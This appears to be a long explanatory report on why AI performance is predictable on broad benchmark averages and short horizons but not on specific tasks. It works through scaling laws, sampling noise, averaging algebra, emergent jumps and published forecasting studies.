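# Why AI performance may be predictable on broad measures over short horizons but not on specific tasks

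## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Forecasting AI performance means estimating how well future models will do on tests of their abilities. Developers do it before they pay for a large training run, and people who worry about the effects of AI do it to get some warning. Most of the work concerns large language models, which are trained to predict text.

A recurring claim in this field is that AI performance is predictable on broad measures, which pool the results of many tasks, and over short horizons, but that neither makes the score on a specific task predictable. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at the AI company Anthropic, is an early statement of the contrast between the general and the specific. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as a broad measure, a short horizon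 and a good prediction, so this section starts by defining them.

### Benchmarks, compute and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Each problem is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice benchmark will score about 25% if there are four options and 50% if there are two, so the useful part of the scale starts there rather than at zero.

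Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Forecasters plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so 10^20 is as far from 10^21 as 10^24 is from 10^25. They use this scale because performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than with each fixed addition.

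Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words (or pieces of words). The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and the training loss is the average of these values over the text. If the model gave that word a probability of one quarter, the loss at that point is about 1.39, and it falls to zero as the probability rises to one.

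Loss falls with compute in a very regular way. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, write the usual form as

L(C) = αC^(−β)

where C is compute, L is the part of the loss that more training can remove, and α and β are constants that researchers estimate from past runs. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line. If β were 0.05 (an invented value), each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable loss by about 11%, and it would do so at 10^20 FLOPs and at 10^24 alike. Ganguli and colleagues describe only tiny deviations from such lines over several orders of magnitude.

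Few people outside a laboratory care about loss itself; they want to know whether a model can do a particular job. More compute also improves task scores, though "to a lesser extent", according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

### Four targets

Forecasters can predict an index of many benchmarks, the average score on one benchmark, performance on one task within a benchmark, or the result on a single item.

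According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many benchmarks because its scale is not tied to any outside quantity, but this also makes its scores harder to interpret. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ties its scale to human working time. It timed software engineers on a set of tasks, which now number 228, and reports a task time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. The time horizon also summarizes many tasks in one number, but it is a narrower measure than the index because the tasks are all of roughly one kind.

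The next level down is the average score on a single benchmark, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. The level below that is one kind of problem, such as three-digit addition. The lowest level is a single question, which a model gets right or wrong on each attempt.

Whether a measure is broad or specific is a matter of degree. MMLU is broad compared with one of its subjects but specific compared with an index of many benchmarks. Ganguli and colleagues use it as an example of a specific capability.

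Chance affects a score more when the score is based on fewer items. If a model has a probability p of getting a typical item right, the standard error of its score on n independent items is √(p(1−p)/n). *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses eleven benchmarks. One of them, COPA, has only 100 questions, so the standard error of a single score on it is 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 2 for the others. If the researchers had kept COPA in an average of nine benchmarks, it would have contributed about two-thirds of the average's variance. No forecasting method can remove this sort of error, because two equally able models would differ by several points on COPA by chance. For a single attempt at one item that a model has a 50% chance of getting right, no forecast can do better than guessing.

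### Two forecast horizons

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a prediction reaches, and is unrelated to METR's task time horizon. It can be measured in months, as when predicting the best model's score next spring, or in multiples of training compute, as when predicting what a model would score if it were trained in the same way with ten times as much compute. Hu and colleagues use compute, predicting the rest of a training run from its beginning, while METR's trend line uses release dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that start from either compute or release date.

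Forecasting performance at a given amount of compute is a different problem from forecasting it at a given date. To turn a forecast for ten times the compute into a forecast for a date, somebody must also predict when a developer will use that much. Other things also change over a year, including the training data, the further training that follows the main run, and the tools a model can use. A trend over dates includes the combined effect of all these changes without separating them, which is convenient as long as together they keep improving performance at the same rate. A forecast based on compute alone leaves out much of their effect. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that models trained with similar numbers of FLOPs differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions. So accurate forecasts over a tenfold increase in compute within one training recipe do not show that anybody can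 predict how well the industry's models will perform six months from now.

### Back-tests, and why a good fit is not a good forecast

The most reliable way to test a forecast is to make it and wait for the outcome. A back-test is quicker. The forecaster chooses a past date, fits the method only to what was known by then, and checks the predictions against what happened afterward. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) back-tests AI forecasting systems by posing questions as of past dates and limiting the systems' searches to material published before each date.

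Suppose the best score on a benchmark, recorded every six months, was 20, 26, 31, 38, 43, 46 and 48. We hide the last two scores and predict them from the first five using three methods. The first fits a straight line, the second fits a polynomial with enough terms to pass through all five points, and the third repeats the last known score, 43.

| Half-year | Actual score (%) | Straight line | Polynomial | No change |
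|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.0 | 20 | |
| 2 | 26 | 25.8 | 26 | |
| 3 | 31 | 31.6 | 31 | |
| 4 | 38 | 37.4 | 38 | |
| 5 | 43 | 43.2 | 43 | |
| 6 (hidden) | 46 | 49.0 | 35 | 43 |
| 7 (hidden) | 48 | 54.8 | −4 | 43 |

The polynomial fits the past scores perfectly but then predicts a score below zero. A curve with enough adjustable terms can always match its data, including the bumps, and those bumps then distort its predictions. The straight line is much more sensible and fits every past score to within 0.6 points, but it misses the hidden scores by 3.0 and 6.8 points, which is worse than predicting no change.

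Forecasters in other fields learned long ago that "a model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well," as the statistician Rob Hyndman put it in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016). In a worked example from a fisheries course, *Measures of forecast accuracy*, a model's typical error is 0.177 on the data used to fit it and 0.370 on later data.

METR fitted an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, to its data on AI task time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the same data. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens near a ceiling, and theirs is steepest in June 2025. Its mean squared error on the past data is 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. They warn that these numbers are not directly comparable, because their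 fit minimises squared error in the time horizon itself, the measure used in this comparison, while METR's works on the logarithm. They also say they are showing how fragile existing forecasts are, not offering a rigorous one of their own. They seem right about the fragility. The newest model in their data came out in November 2025, so only results from later models can test which curve predicts better.

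Of the problems with back-tests, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) emphasizes leakage most. Leakage occurs when information from after the supposed forecast date affects the fit. It is easy to exclude later data, but harder to keep knowledge of the outcome from influencing the choice of curve type or benchmark.

Testing from a single starting date can also mislead. Hewamalage and colleagues describe an alternative, the rolling origin, in which the forecaster predicts one step, adds the true value to the data, refits, and predicts the next. Applied to the invented scores from the third half-year on, this gives four one-step forecasts for each method. The straight line misses by 2.4 points on average and the no-change forecast by 4.25, so the line is now more accurate, though it was less accurate from the single starting date. Its last two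 misses (3.0 and 4.8) are still worse than those of the no-change forecast (3 and 2). Most AI benchmarks have histories about this short.

### Measures of error

The simplest measure is the error in percentage points, which is the difference between the predicted and actual scores. A forecast of 50% for a model that scores 40% is 10 points too high, or 25% too high in relative terms. The mean absolute error is the average size of these errors in points.

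Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. For errors e₁ to eₙ,

RMSE = √((e₁² + … + eₙ²)/n)

RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so large misses count for more. In the table, the straight line's errors on the hidden scores average 4.9 points and have an RMSE of 5.3. On the five scores used to fit the line, the RMSE is 0.4.

Some forecasts give a range instead of a single number. The test for these is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, and its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true values.

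These figures mean little without a naive baseline to compare them with. An RMSE of 5 points is impressive if scores have moved by 40 points, but useless if they have moved by 3. A benchmark can also be easy to forecast because its scores barely change. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap*, accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice reading test, was still at chance (50.8%) at the largest compute budget, so "no change" would have been an almost perfect forecast. High coverage is easy to get by making intervals wide, since an interval from 0 to 100 contains every possible score. Interval width therefore needs a baseline too, such as the last score plus or minus the usual change.

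The results of Hu and colleagues show how much a baseline can change the assessment of a forecast. One of the methods they compare is a sigmoid that converts loss into accuracy. On MMLU its average error is 3.6 points, only slightly better than the 3.9 points from always predicting the average accuracy in the training data. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the sigmoid's error is larger, at 4.0 points, but it improves more on the same baseline, which is off by 6.6.

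A forecast of no change is easy to beat when scores are climbing steadily, so a fairer test may add a second baseline that repeats the last gain. But when a series follows a random walk, no change is the best forecast, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. One way to score a method is to divide its error by the baseline's, so that a ratio below 1 counts as skill. This is especially important for broad measures because an average varies less than its parts, so raw errors on it will usually be smaller even if the forecaster has no more insight into it.

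### The contrast as Ganguli and colleagues drew it

Ganguli and colleagues use "smooth general capability scaling" to mean that loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale and that, as it falls, scores on many tasks improve on average. They say explicitly that this pattern does not imply smooth progress on any particular task.

Three examples from earlier papers show sudden gains on specific tasks as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did three-digit addition correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on the multiple-choice test MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google models solved 6% of programming problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138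 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

These examples were picked after the fact, and nobody had made a forecast that then failed. Part of the abruptness comes from the spacing of the models, since the GPT-3 model that scored 80% is thirteen times the size of the one that scored 8%. The paper gives only the researchers' impression of how common such jumps are, which is that they occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. The researchers call for a systematic study.

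Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that a simple linear trend fit closely in 39% of cases. The other 61% may include scores that stayed flat, fluctuated or fell, as well as scores that jumped. A better choice of scoring rule removes some, but not all, of the irregularity, according to the evidence review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026).

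The 2022 statement concerns scale and sets no time limit. Forecasts about dates need to be restricted to short horizons, because an exponential and a sigmoid that fit the same history will give similar answers for the next few months but very different ones for five years out.

Forecasters give three reasons why broad measures should be easier to predict, all with some root in the 2022 paper. First, the ups and downs of separate tasks partly cancel when pooled, which the paper compares to seasonal averages being easier to predict than daily weather. Second, some tasks begin to improve early and others late, so the overall trend cannot be used to predict when a given task will improve. Third, a score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to draw out what the model can do. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, forecast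 that at the start of 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and general-purpose systems with little elicitation would score 54%.

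## Why an average moves more smoothly than its parts

Averaging across benchmark tasks cancels forecast errors only to the extent that the errors have separate causes. A few lines of algebra show how much error averaging removes.

### Shared error and own error

Suppose a forecaster predicts the scores on n tasks. Write the error on task i as

eᵢ = s + uᵢ

where s is an error common to every task and uᵢ belongs to task i alone. A wrong guess about how much compute developers will buy goes into s. If a developer happens to add a lot of chess games to the training data, the resulting error on a chess benchmark goes into that benchmark's u. Assume that all these errors are zero on average and unrelated to one another, with typical sizes σₛ and σᵤ. (The typical size is the root mean square, and its square is the variance.)

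The error of the average is then

s + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n

The shared error is still there in full, because the average of n copies of s is s. The variances of unrelated errors add up, so the sum of the u's has variance nσᵤ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σᵤ²/n. The typical error of the average is therefore

√(σₛ² + σᵤ²/n)

Take a shared error of 3 points and an own error of 15.

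| Tasks in the average | Shared variance | Own variance ÷ n | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 225 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 9 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.02 | 3.0 |

Going from one task to 25 removes 11 points of error, and going from 25 to 100 removes less than one. The error never falls below 3 points, no matter how many tasks are added, because averaging removes only the surprises that affect single tasks, not those that affect all of them.

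Statisticians usually write the same result in terms of correlation. A lecture from Carnegie Mellon University derives it for m quantities that each have variance σ², where each pair has correlation ρ. Their average has variance σ²(1/m + ρ(m−1)/m), which approaches ρσ² as m grows. In the example, σ² is 234 and ρ is about 0.04. A correlation that small would be hard to notice by comparing any two tasks, but it accounts for half the variance of a 25-task average and 80% of the variance of a 100-task average.

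Random forests predict by averaging the outputs of many decision trees. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* explains that correlation between the trees limits the benefits of averaging, so designers make the trees less alike. Someone building a broad measure of AI performance could likewise choose dissimilar tasks.

Real tasks come in families, so it is too simple to divide their variation into a part shared by all tasks and a part specific to each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of these families on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its grade-school maths templates into many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much one small model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each set had one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten variants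 of each of ten templates. The template accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in whether the model succeeded, so going from five to ten variants per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Even a weak correlation between related tasks makes averaging less effective. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, and for a typical system Qiu attributes only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes to the repository. Yet 40 tasks from two repositories measured a system's score only about as precisely as 26 tasks picked at random. The same arithmetic applies to errors in forecasting a score, so an index of 40 benchmarks that includes 30 maths contests may average away much less error than an index of 40 unrelated benchmarks would.

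The shared error also limits how far ahead an average can be forecast. If a forecaster misjudges the general rate of progress by 3 points a year, the shared error is 3 points after one year and 15 after five, however many tasks are in the average. A change in how developers build models can also cause shared error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits one general capability score per model to 38 benchmarks and finds that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived.

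### A hundred tasks that each jump once

An average also smooths out real jumps in performance. Imagine 100 tasks on which models score 0% until training compute reaches some threshold and 100% from then on. The thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOPs, so each tenfold increase in compute within that range raises the average by 25 points. The average rises in one-point steps, which look like a straight line on most graphs, even though every task improves in a single jump.

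Now suppose the average is 40%. A forecaster who extends the line will correctly predict 65% after ten times more compute. But the line is little help in predicting which of the 60 tasks still at zero will jump. Twenty-five of them will, so a forecaster who knows nothing about their order can only give each a 42% chance. Each task's actual score will be 0 or 100, so a forecast of 42 has a typical error of 49 points.

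The even spacing makes the average look more predictable than it is. If the 60 remaining thresholds instead fall at random over the rest of the range, the forecast of 65% has a typical error of 3.8 points. That is still a thirteenth of the error on a single task, even though both errors come from not knowing where each threshold lies.

The average rises smoothly because the thresholds are spread out. If 60 of the 100 fell between 10^23 and 10^23.1 FLOPs, the average would jump by 60 points for 26% more compute. This could happen if many tasks depended on one missing skill, such as keeping track of a long set of instructions. The error in the earlier formula would then be mostly shared, so averaging over 100 tasks would hardly reduce it.

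*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of training loss in which a network learns discrete chunks of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently used. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and that lacking a skill adds the same amount to the loss each time it is needed. Once a model has learned the n most common skills, the loss from the skills it still lacks is proportional to the sum of their frequencies, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. With a = 1, learning ten times as many skills cuts this remaining loss to about a tenth. So a sequence of all-or-nothing steps adds up to the kind of smooth power law that researchers see in training loss.

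The theory has some support. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its prediction on toy datasets. They also report, tentatively, that the frequencies of the skills they could identify in large language models roughly follow a power law with the steepness the theory predicts. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes the toy data as many separate puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law. The loss curve becomes smooth only in the limit of a large number of skills, and with just a handful the loss would fall in visible steps.

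If models learned skills in order of frequency, a forecaster might be able to predict which task comes next, but would need to know how often each skill appears in the training data and which skills a given benchmark requires. The order is also disputed. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews some accounts that stress frequency and others that stress dependence between skills. In the latter, models learn component tasks before composite ones, or one skill sets off others in a "domino" effect, which could make their thresholds bunch together.

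A smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes in practice as well as in theory. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a method that splits up the changes in loss during training and groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways. In synthetic arithmetic and English text, they found groups with breakthroughs that did not show in the overall loss. The method works from a record of the training, so it helps explain past jumps but cannot yet predict new ones.

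### Noise from the choice of items

Even if a forecaster knows a model's true success rate exactly, the measured score will still differ from it somewhat, because a benchmark contains a limited number of items. For a model with a 50% success rate, the formula from the previous section gives a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 items and 0.5 points on 10,000.

Sampling error is larger when comparing two models. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points on 100 items, so a real gain of 5 points from one release to the next could easily look like no change or like a gain of 12. On 10,000 items, the same gain would be about seven standard errors and easy to detect. A broad measure that pools 100 benchmarks of 100 items each has those 10,000 items, so its trend can look smooth even when the trend on every benchmark in it looks erratic.

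Both figures are calculated as if the items were unrelated. When several questions concern the same passage of text, a model that misreads the passage tends to get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recalculated the standard errors on two popular benchmarks that group questions this way and found that they could be more than three times as large as those that ignore the grouping. The usual formula may not work for small benchmarks, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred items.

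The formula is least accurate near zero. If a model gets none of 100 items right, the estimated success rate and the estimated standard error are both 0, which implies certainty that the model can never succeed. Yet a model with a true success rate of 1% would score zero on such a test 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would do so about 5% of the time.

### Why nobody can date a task that is still near zero

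Suppose today's best model succeeds 1% of the time on each of two tasks, A and B. On both, the success rate follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, so the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) grow by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in compute. That factor is 11 for A and 891 for B.

| Training compute | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of today's | 0.09 | 0.001 |
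| Today's | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times today's | 3 | 21 |
| 10 times today's | 10 | 90 |
| 100 times today's | 55 | over 99.9 |

Task A reaches 50% with about 82 times today's compute, and task B with less than five times. Their histories differ only in the previous model's success rate, which was 0.09% on task A and 0.001% on task B. On a 100-item benchmark, that model would almost certainly have scored zero on both. A tester would have needed about 3,300 items to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success on task A.

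A good forecast of general progress does not solve this. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the sigmoid function, C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. A single score of 1% fixes the product α(C − D) at about −4.6, but leaves α and D unknown. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier value of C has risen by about 0.55 units a year. If that continued exactly, a benchmark with an α of 2 (an invented value) would go from 1% to 50% in 4.2 years, while one with an α of 8 would take about one year.

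Their own fit has this problem. Most scores on the newest benchmarks are on what they call the "flat part of the sigmoid", so the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are very uncertain and probably too high. They also point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

With sigmoids, the obstacle is only measurement, because the tail of the curve contains its slope and a tester with enough items could find it. Other curves may be harder to extrapolate. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) fit performance with stretches of power law joined at "breaks", where the slope changes. One of their test cases is a puzzle on which a small network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. After averaging more than 100 training runs for each point,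 they could extrapolate the later improvement accurately. They then simulated the same curve without noise and found that extrapolation past a break still worked only if the fitted points came close enough to it.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), an earlier paper on curves of this kind, describes a method that could predict the rest of the curve for four-digit addition only after the slope had changed. The change came at a training set of about 415 examples, but the method needed results from training sets of at least 720. The paper mentions other cases in which points from before a break did improve the extrapolation, but it reports that no method existed for extrapolating to a sharp break far beyond the last fitted point.

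### Epoch's argument against extrapolating from what AI can do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) sees this difficulty as a reason to forecast differently. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence, but objects to using it for tasks they cannot do at all or do very badly. Forecasters who extrapolate tend to assume that future systems will be like present ones but better, with abilities that spread gradually to similar tasks.

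The essay's evidence is historical. In a 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that what computers could do depended on what programmers could write down as rules, and deep learning then proved this wrong. Later writers described AI as a way to make prediction cheaper, shortly before systems that generate text and images became dominant. A 2016 table of important AI capabilities, by the researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and question answering. Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for better language models, but not for ten years of AI progress, because it starts from the tasks already exposed to automation.

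Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do these tasks and gives an idea of the resources they require. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 in the first 30 years of life (about a billion seconds). A large training run in 2023 used about as many. Developers can also match the amount of data a person sees, at least for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The size of the genome suggests that such an algorithm would take up much less than 100 megabytes, and thermodynamic limits suggest that evolution used much less than 10^45 FLOPs to find it.

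Erdil puts the compute needed to find good enough algorithms somewhere between what the field has already spent, probably 10^26 to 10^30 FLOPs, and 10^45 FLOPs, and treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 orders of magnitude above 10^30, which gives a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. Halving this to allow for errors in the model leaves 10%, but Erdil expects the true figure to be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

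The essay also uses Moravec's paradox to predict the order in which AI will match people at different tasks. The paradox is that machines struggle with perception and movement, which people find easy. Evolution has had a very long time to refine the brain's algorithms for perception and movement, and much less for science. So Erdil expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning sooner than at physical work.

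The examples above support the criticism. A straight line through the last two scores on task B would predict 2% after the next tenfold increase in compute, when the true figure is 90%. Even on task A, which improves more slowly, it would predict 2% when the true figure is 10%. The 2016 table also shows that a broad average can be smooth and still leave out the tasks that will matter most in ten years, because nobody thought to include them.

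But the same examples give no reason to expect that any particular task at zero will improve soon. Task A and task B look alike. Erdil's historical cases are all abilities that did emerge. The essay doesn't count the abilities that forecasters expected but that stayed near zero, so it is hard to know how often a prediction of a sudden rise would have been right.

The brain-based calculation does not fill this gap either, because it gives the chance that AI will reach human level in general by 2030, while forecasting one benchmark requires a score at a date. It follows the same logic as the 60 tasks still at zero, with a single threshold at an unknown point in a range and a probability equal to the share of the range that developers will cover. The result depends heavily on the ends of that range. The probability is 20% for a range from 10^30 to 10^45, but it falls to 16% if the range starts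 at 10^26 and would rise to 38% if the range instead ran from 10^30 to 10^38. The 10^45 ceiling is a physical limit on evolution's search, not an estimate of what the search needs, so it could well be far too high. The ordering of tasks is more useful for specific forecasts, though it also lacks dates.

For a single task, it may be more practical to wait until its score rises above zero and extrapolate from there. Tasks A and B become easy to tell apart after a threefold increase in compute, when one scores 3% and the other 21%. But by then, task B needs only about 1.6 times more compute to reach 50%.

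## Controlled training runs: smooth loss, irregular task scores

The cleanest evidence on predictability comes from families of models that differ only in size and training length. Because their data and tools are the same, an unexpected score must come from scale, chance or the test itself.

Loss is very predictable in such families. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a few small runs to predict the loss of two much larger ones to within 0.7%. One of the larger runs used about 300 times as much compute as the small runs combined. Task scores from the same models are much less regular, partly because of how a benchmark converts a model's probabilities into scores.

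### How a multiple-choice item gets its mark

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed this process step by step in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. One family, Pythia, has eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points during training.

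Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer, which is the loss on that answer with its sign reversed. Taking the exponential gives the answer's probability among all the texts the model could have written. Dividing this by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share. The model gets the question right if that share is the largest. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

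For every item, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely each step's result correlates with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the log-probability has a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of items. Taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the models, so it doesn't affect a rank correlation. But when the calculation includes the wrong options, only about 40% of items stay above 0.75. Correlations for the Brier score are about as weak as those for the shares, and correlations for accuracy are weaker. The other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Across all combinations of benchmark, family and summary statistic, the expected order of the steps held at least 82% of the time.

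Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer to a four-option question from 0.02 to 0.04, but raises one wrong option from 0.015 to 0.05. The other two options stay at 0.005 each. If the most probable option counts as the model's answer, the smaller model gets the question right and the larger model gets it wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
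| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 | better |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 | better |
| Its share among the four options | 44% | 40% | worse |
| Brier score | 0.44 | 0.62 | worse |
| Mark | right | wrong | worse |

The larger model assigns the correct option twice as much probability as the smaller one does, but gets the item wrong. A model always gets the item right if it assigns the correct option more than half the probability, because no other option can then have more. Below half, the result also depends on how the rest is divided. A model that assigns the correct option 40% is right if the remaining 60% is spread evenly over three other options and wrong if it is all on one of them.

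To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice question, a forecaster needs a trend for each wrong option as well as for the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found some hope of finding such trends, because the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, perhaps because larger models get better at recognising plausible answers. However, the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one, and they left to later work whether anyone can extrapolate these trends for single questions.

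They also argue that shifts in probability among wrong options don't average out over a benchmark, since such a shift may or may not change a mark, depending on how close each option's probability was to the right answer's. This is a good reason not to predict accuracy from the average probability of the right answer. But changes in marks can still partly cancel. If a wrong option overtakes the right answer on some items and drops behind it on others, the total score changes less than the individual marks do. Shifts that many items share, such as rising probability on wrong answers that sound plausible, don't cancel in this way. The correlations are for single items, so they don't show how erratic the score on a whole benchmark is.

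### Predicting an average and its parts

Gadre and colleagues did measure whole benchmarks. Their forecast has two stages. One curve predicts loss from compute, and a second converts loss into the average share of wrong answers on 17 benchmarks:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. As loss falls, the exponential term grows and the share of wrong answers shrinks. They fitted this second curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict a model with 6.9 billion parameters that took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. They did this separately for three collections of training text. The table gives the size of each error as a percentage of the true share of wrong answers.

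| Training text | Average of 17 | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 |
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 |

If the model got 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong (an invented figure), a relative error of 80% would put the forecast off by 24 percentage points. The forecast errors for the average across tasks are tiny by comparison. This is probably the clearest demonstration that a forecast can succeed on a broad measure and fail on the tasks within it.

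The gap in error between single tasks and the average is larger than averaging alone can explain. The twelve single-task forecasts have a typical (root mean square) error of about 37%. If 17 tasks had unrelated errors of that size, their average would still be off by about 9%, but the worst of the three forecasts of the average was off by less than 3%. The four tasks may be unusually hard to predict, and one of them, OpenBookQA, isn't among the 17. Gadre and colleagues also chose the formula because it suited the average, so it may not suit individual tasks.

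Luck may also have contributed to the forecast's accuracy. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the error on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model accounts for most of the compute in the fit, so without it the forecast horizon grew from 20 times the compute to more than 200 times.

The choice of tasks also made the forecast easier. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 benchmarks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. This excluded tasks with scores still near zero or chance, which are almost no help in predicting when scores will rise. They report that adding tasks such as MMLU, on which their models were close to guessing, does not invalidate the result. But a score that stays at chance is easy to predict, so this is a weak test. A later section covers a better test, the forecasts that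 developers made for GPT-4 and Llama 3 before training finished.

### Six patterns in the same data

Lourie and colleagues reanalysed the results on all 46 of these tasks. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line once they had suitably transformed the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups by how the score changed as loss improved. In inverse scaling, the score gets worse as models get better at predicting text. Nonmonotonic scores change direction at least once. Noisy scores improve, but with so much scatter that the trend is hard to determine, and trendless scores show no clear direction. In breakthrough scaling, the score roughly follows a sigmoid.

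Some of these patterns are harder to forecast than others. A score that falls steadily may be easy to extrapolate, and more test items or repeated runs may make a noisy score easier to predict. Nonmonotonic and breakthrough scores are harder, because small models can follow a clear trend that does not continue in larger ones. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is nonmonotonic in these data, yet it is one of the 17 tasks whose average score Gadre and colleagues predicted well.

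Lourie and colleagues found that the 39% depends on which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure loss on the same text. When they used web text, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve for HellaSwag. When they used text from 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do far better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. For CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, switching the text reversed which training data looked better. A model that has seen little code will have a high loss on code, even if it has the knowledge of everyday life that HellaSwag tests.

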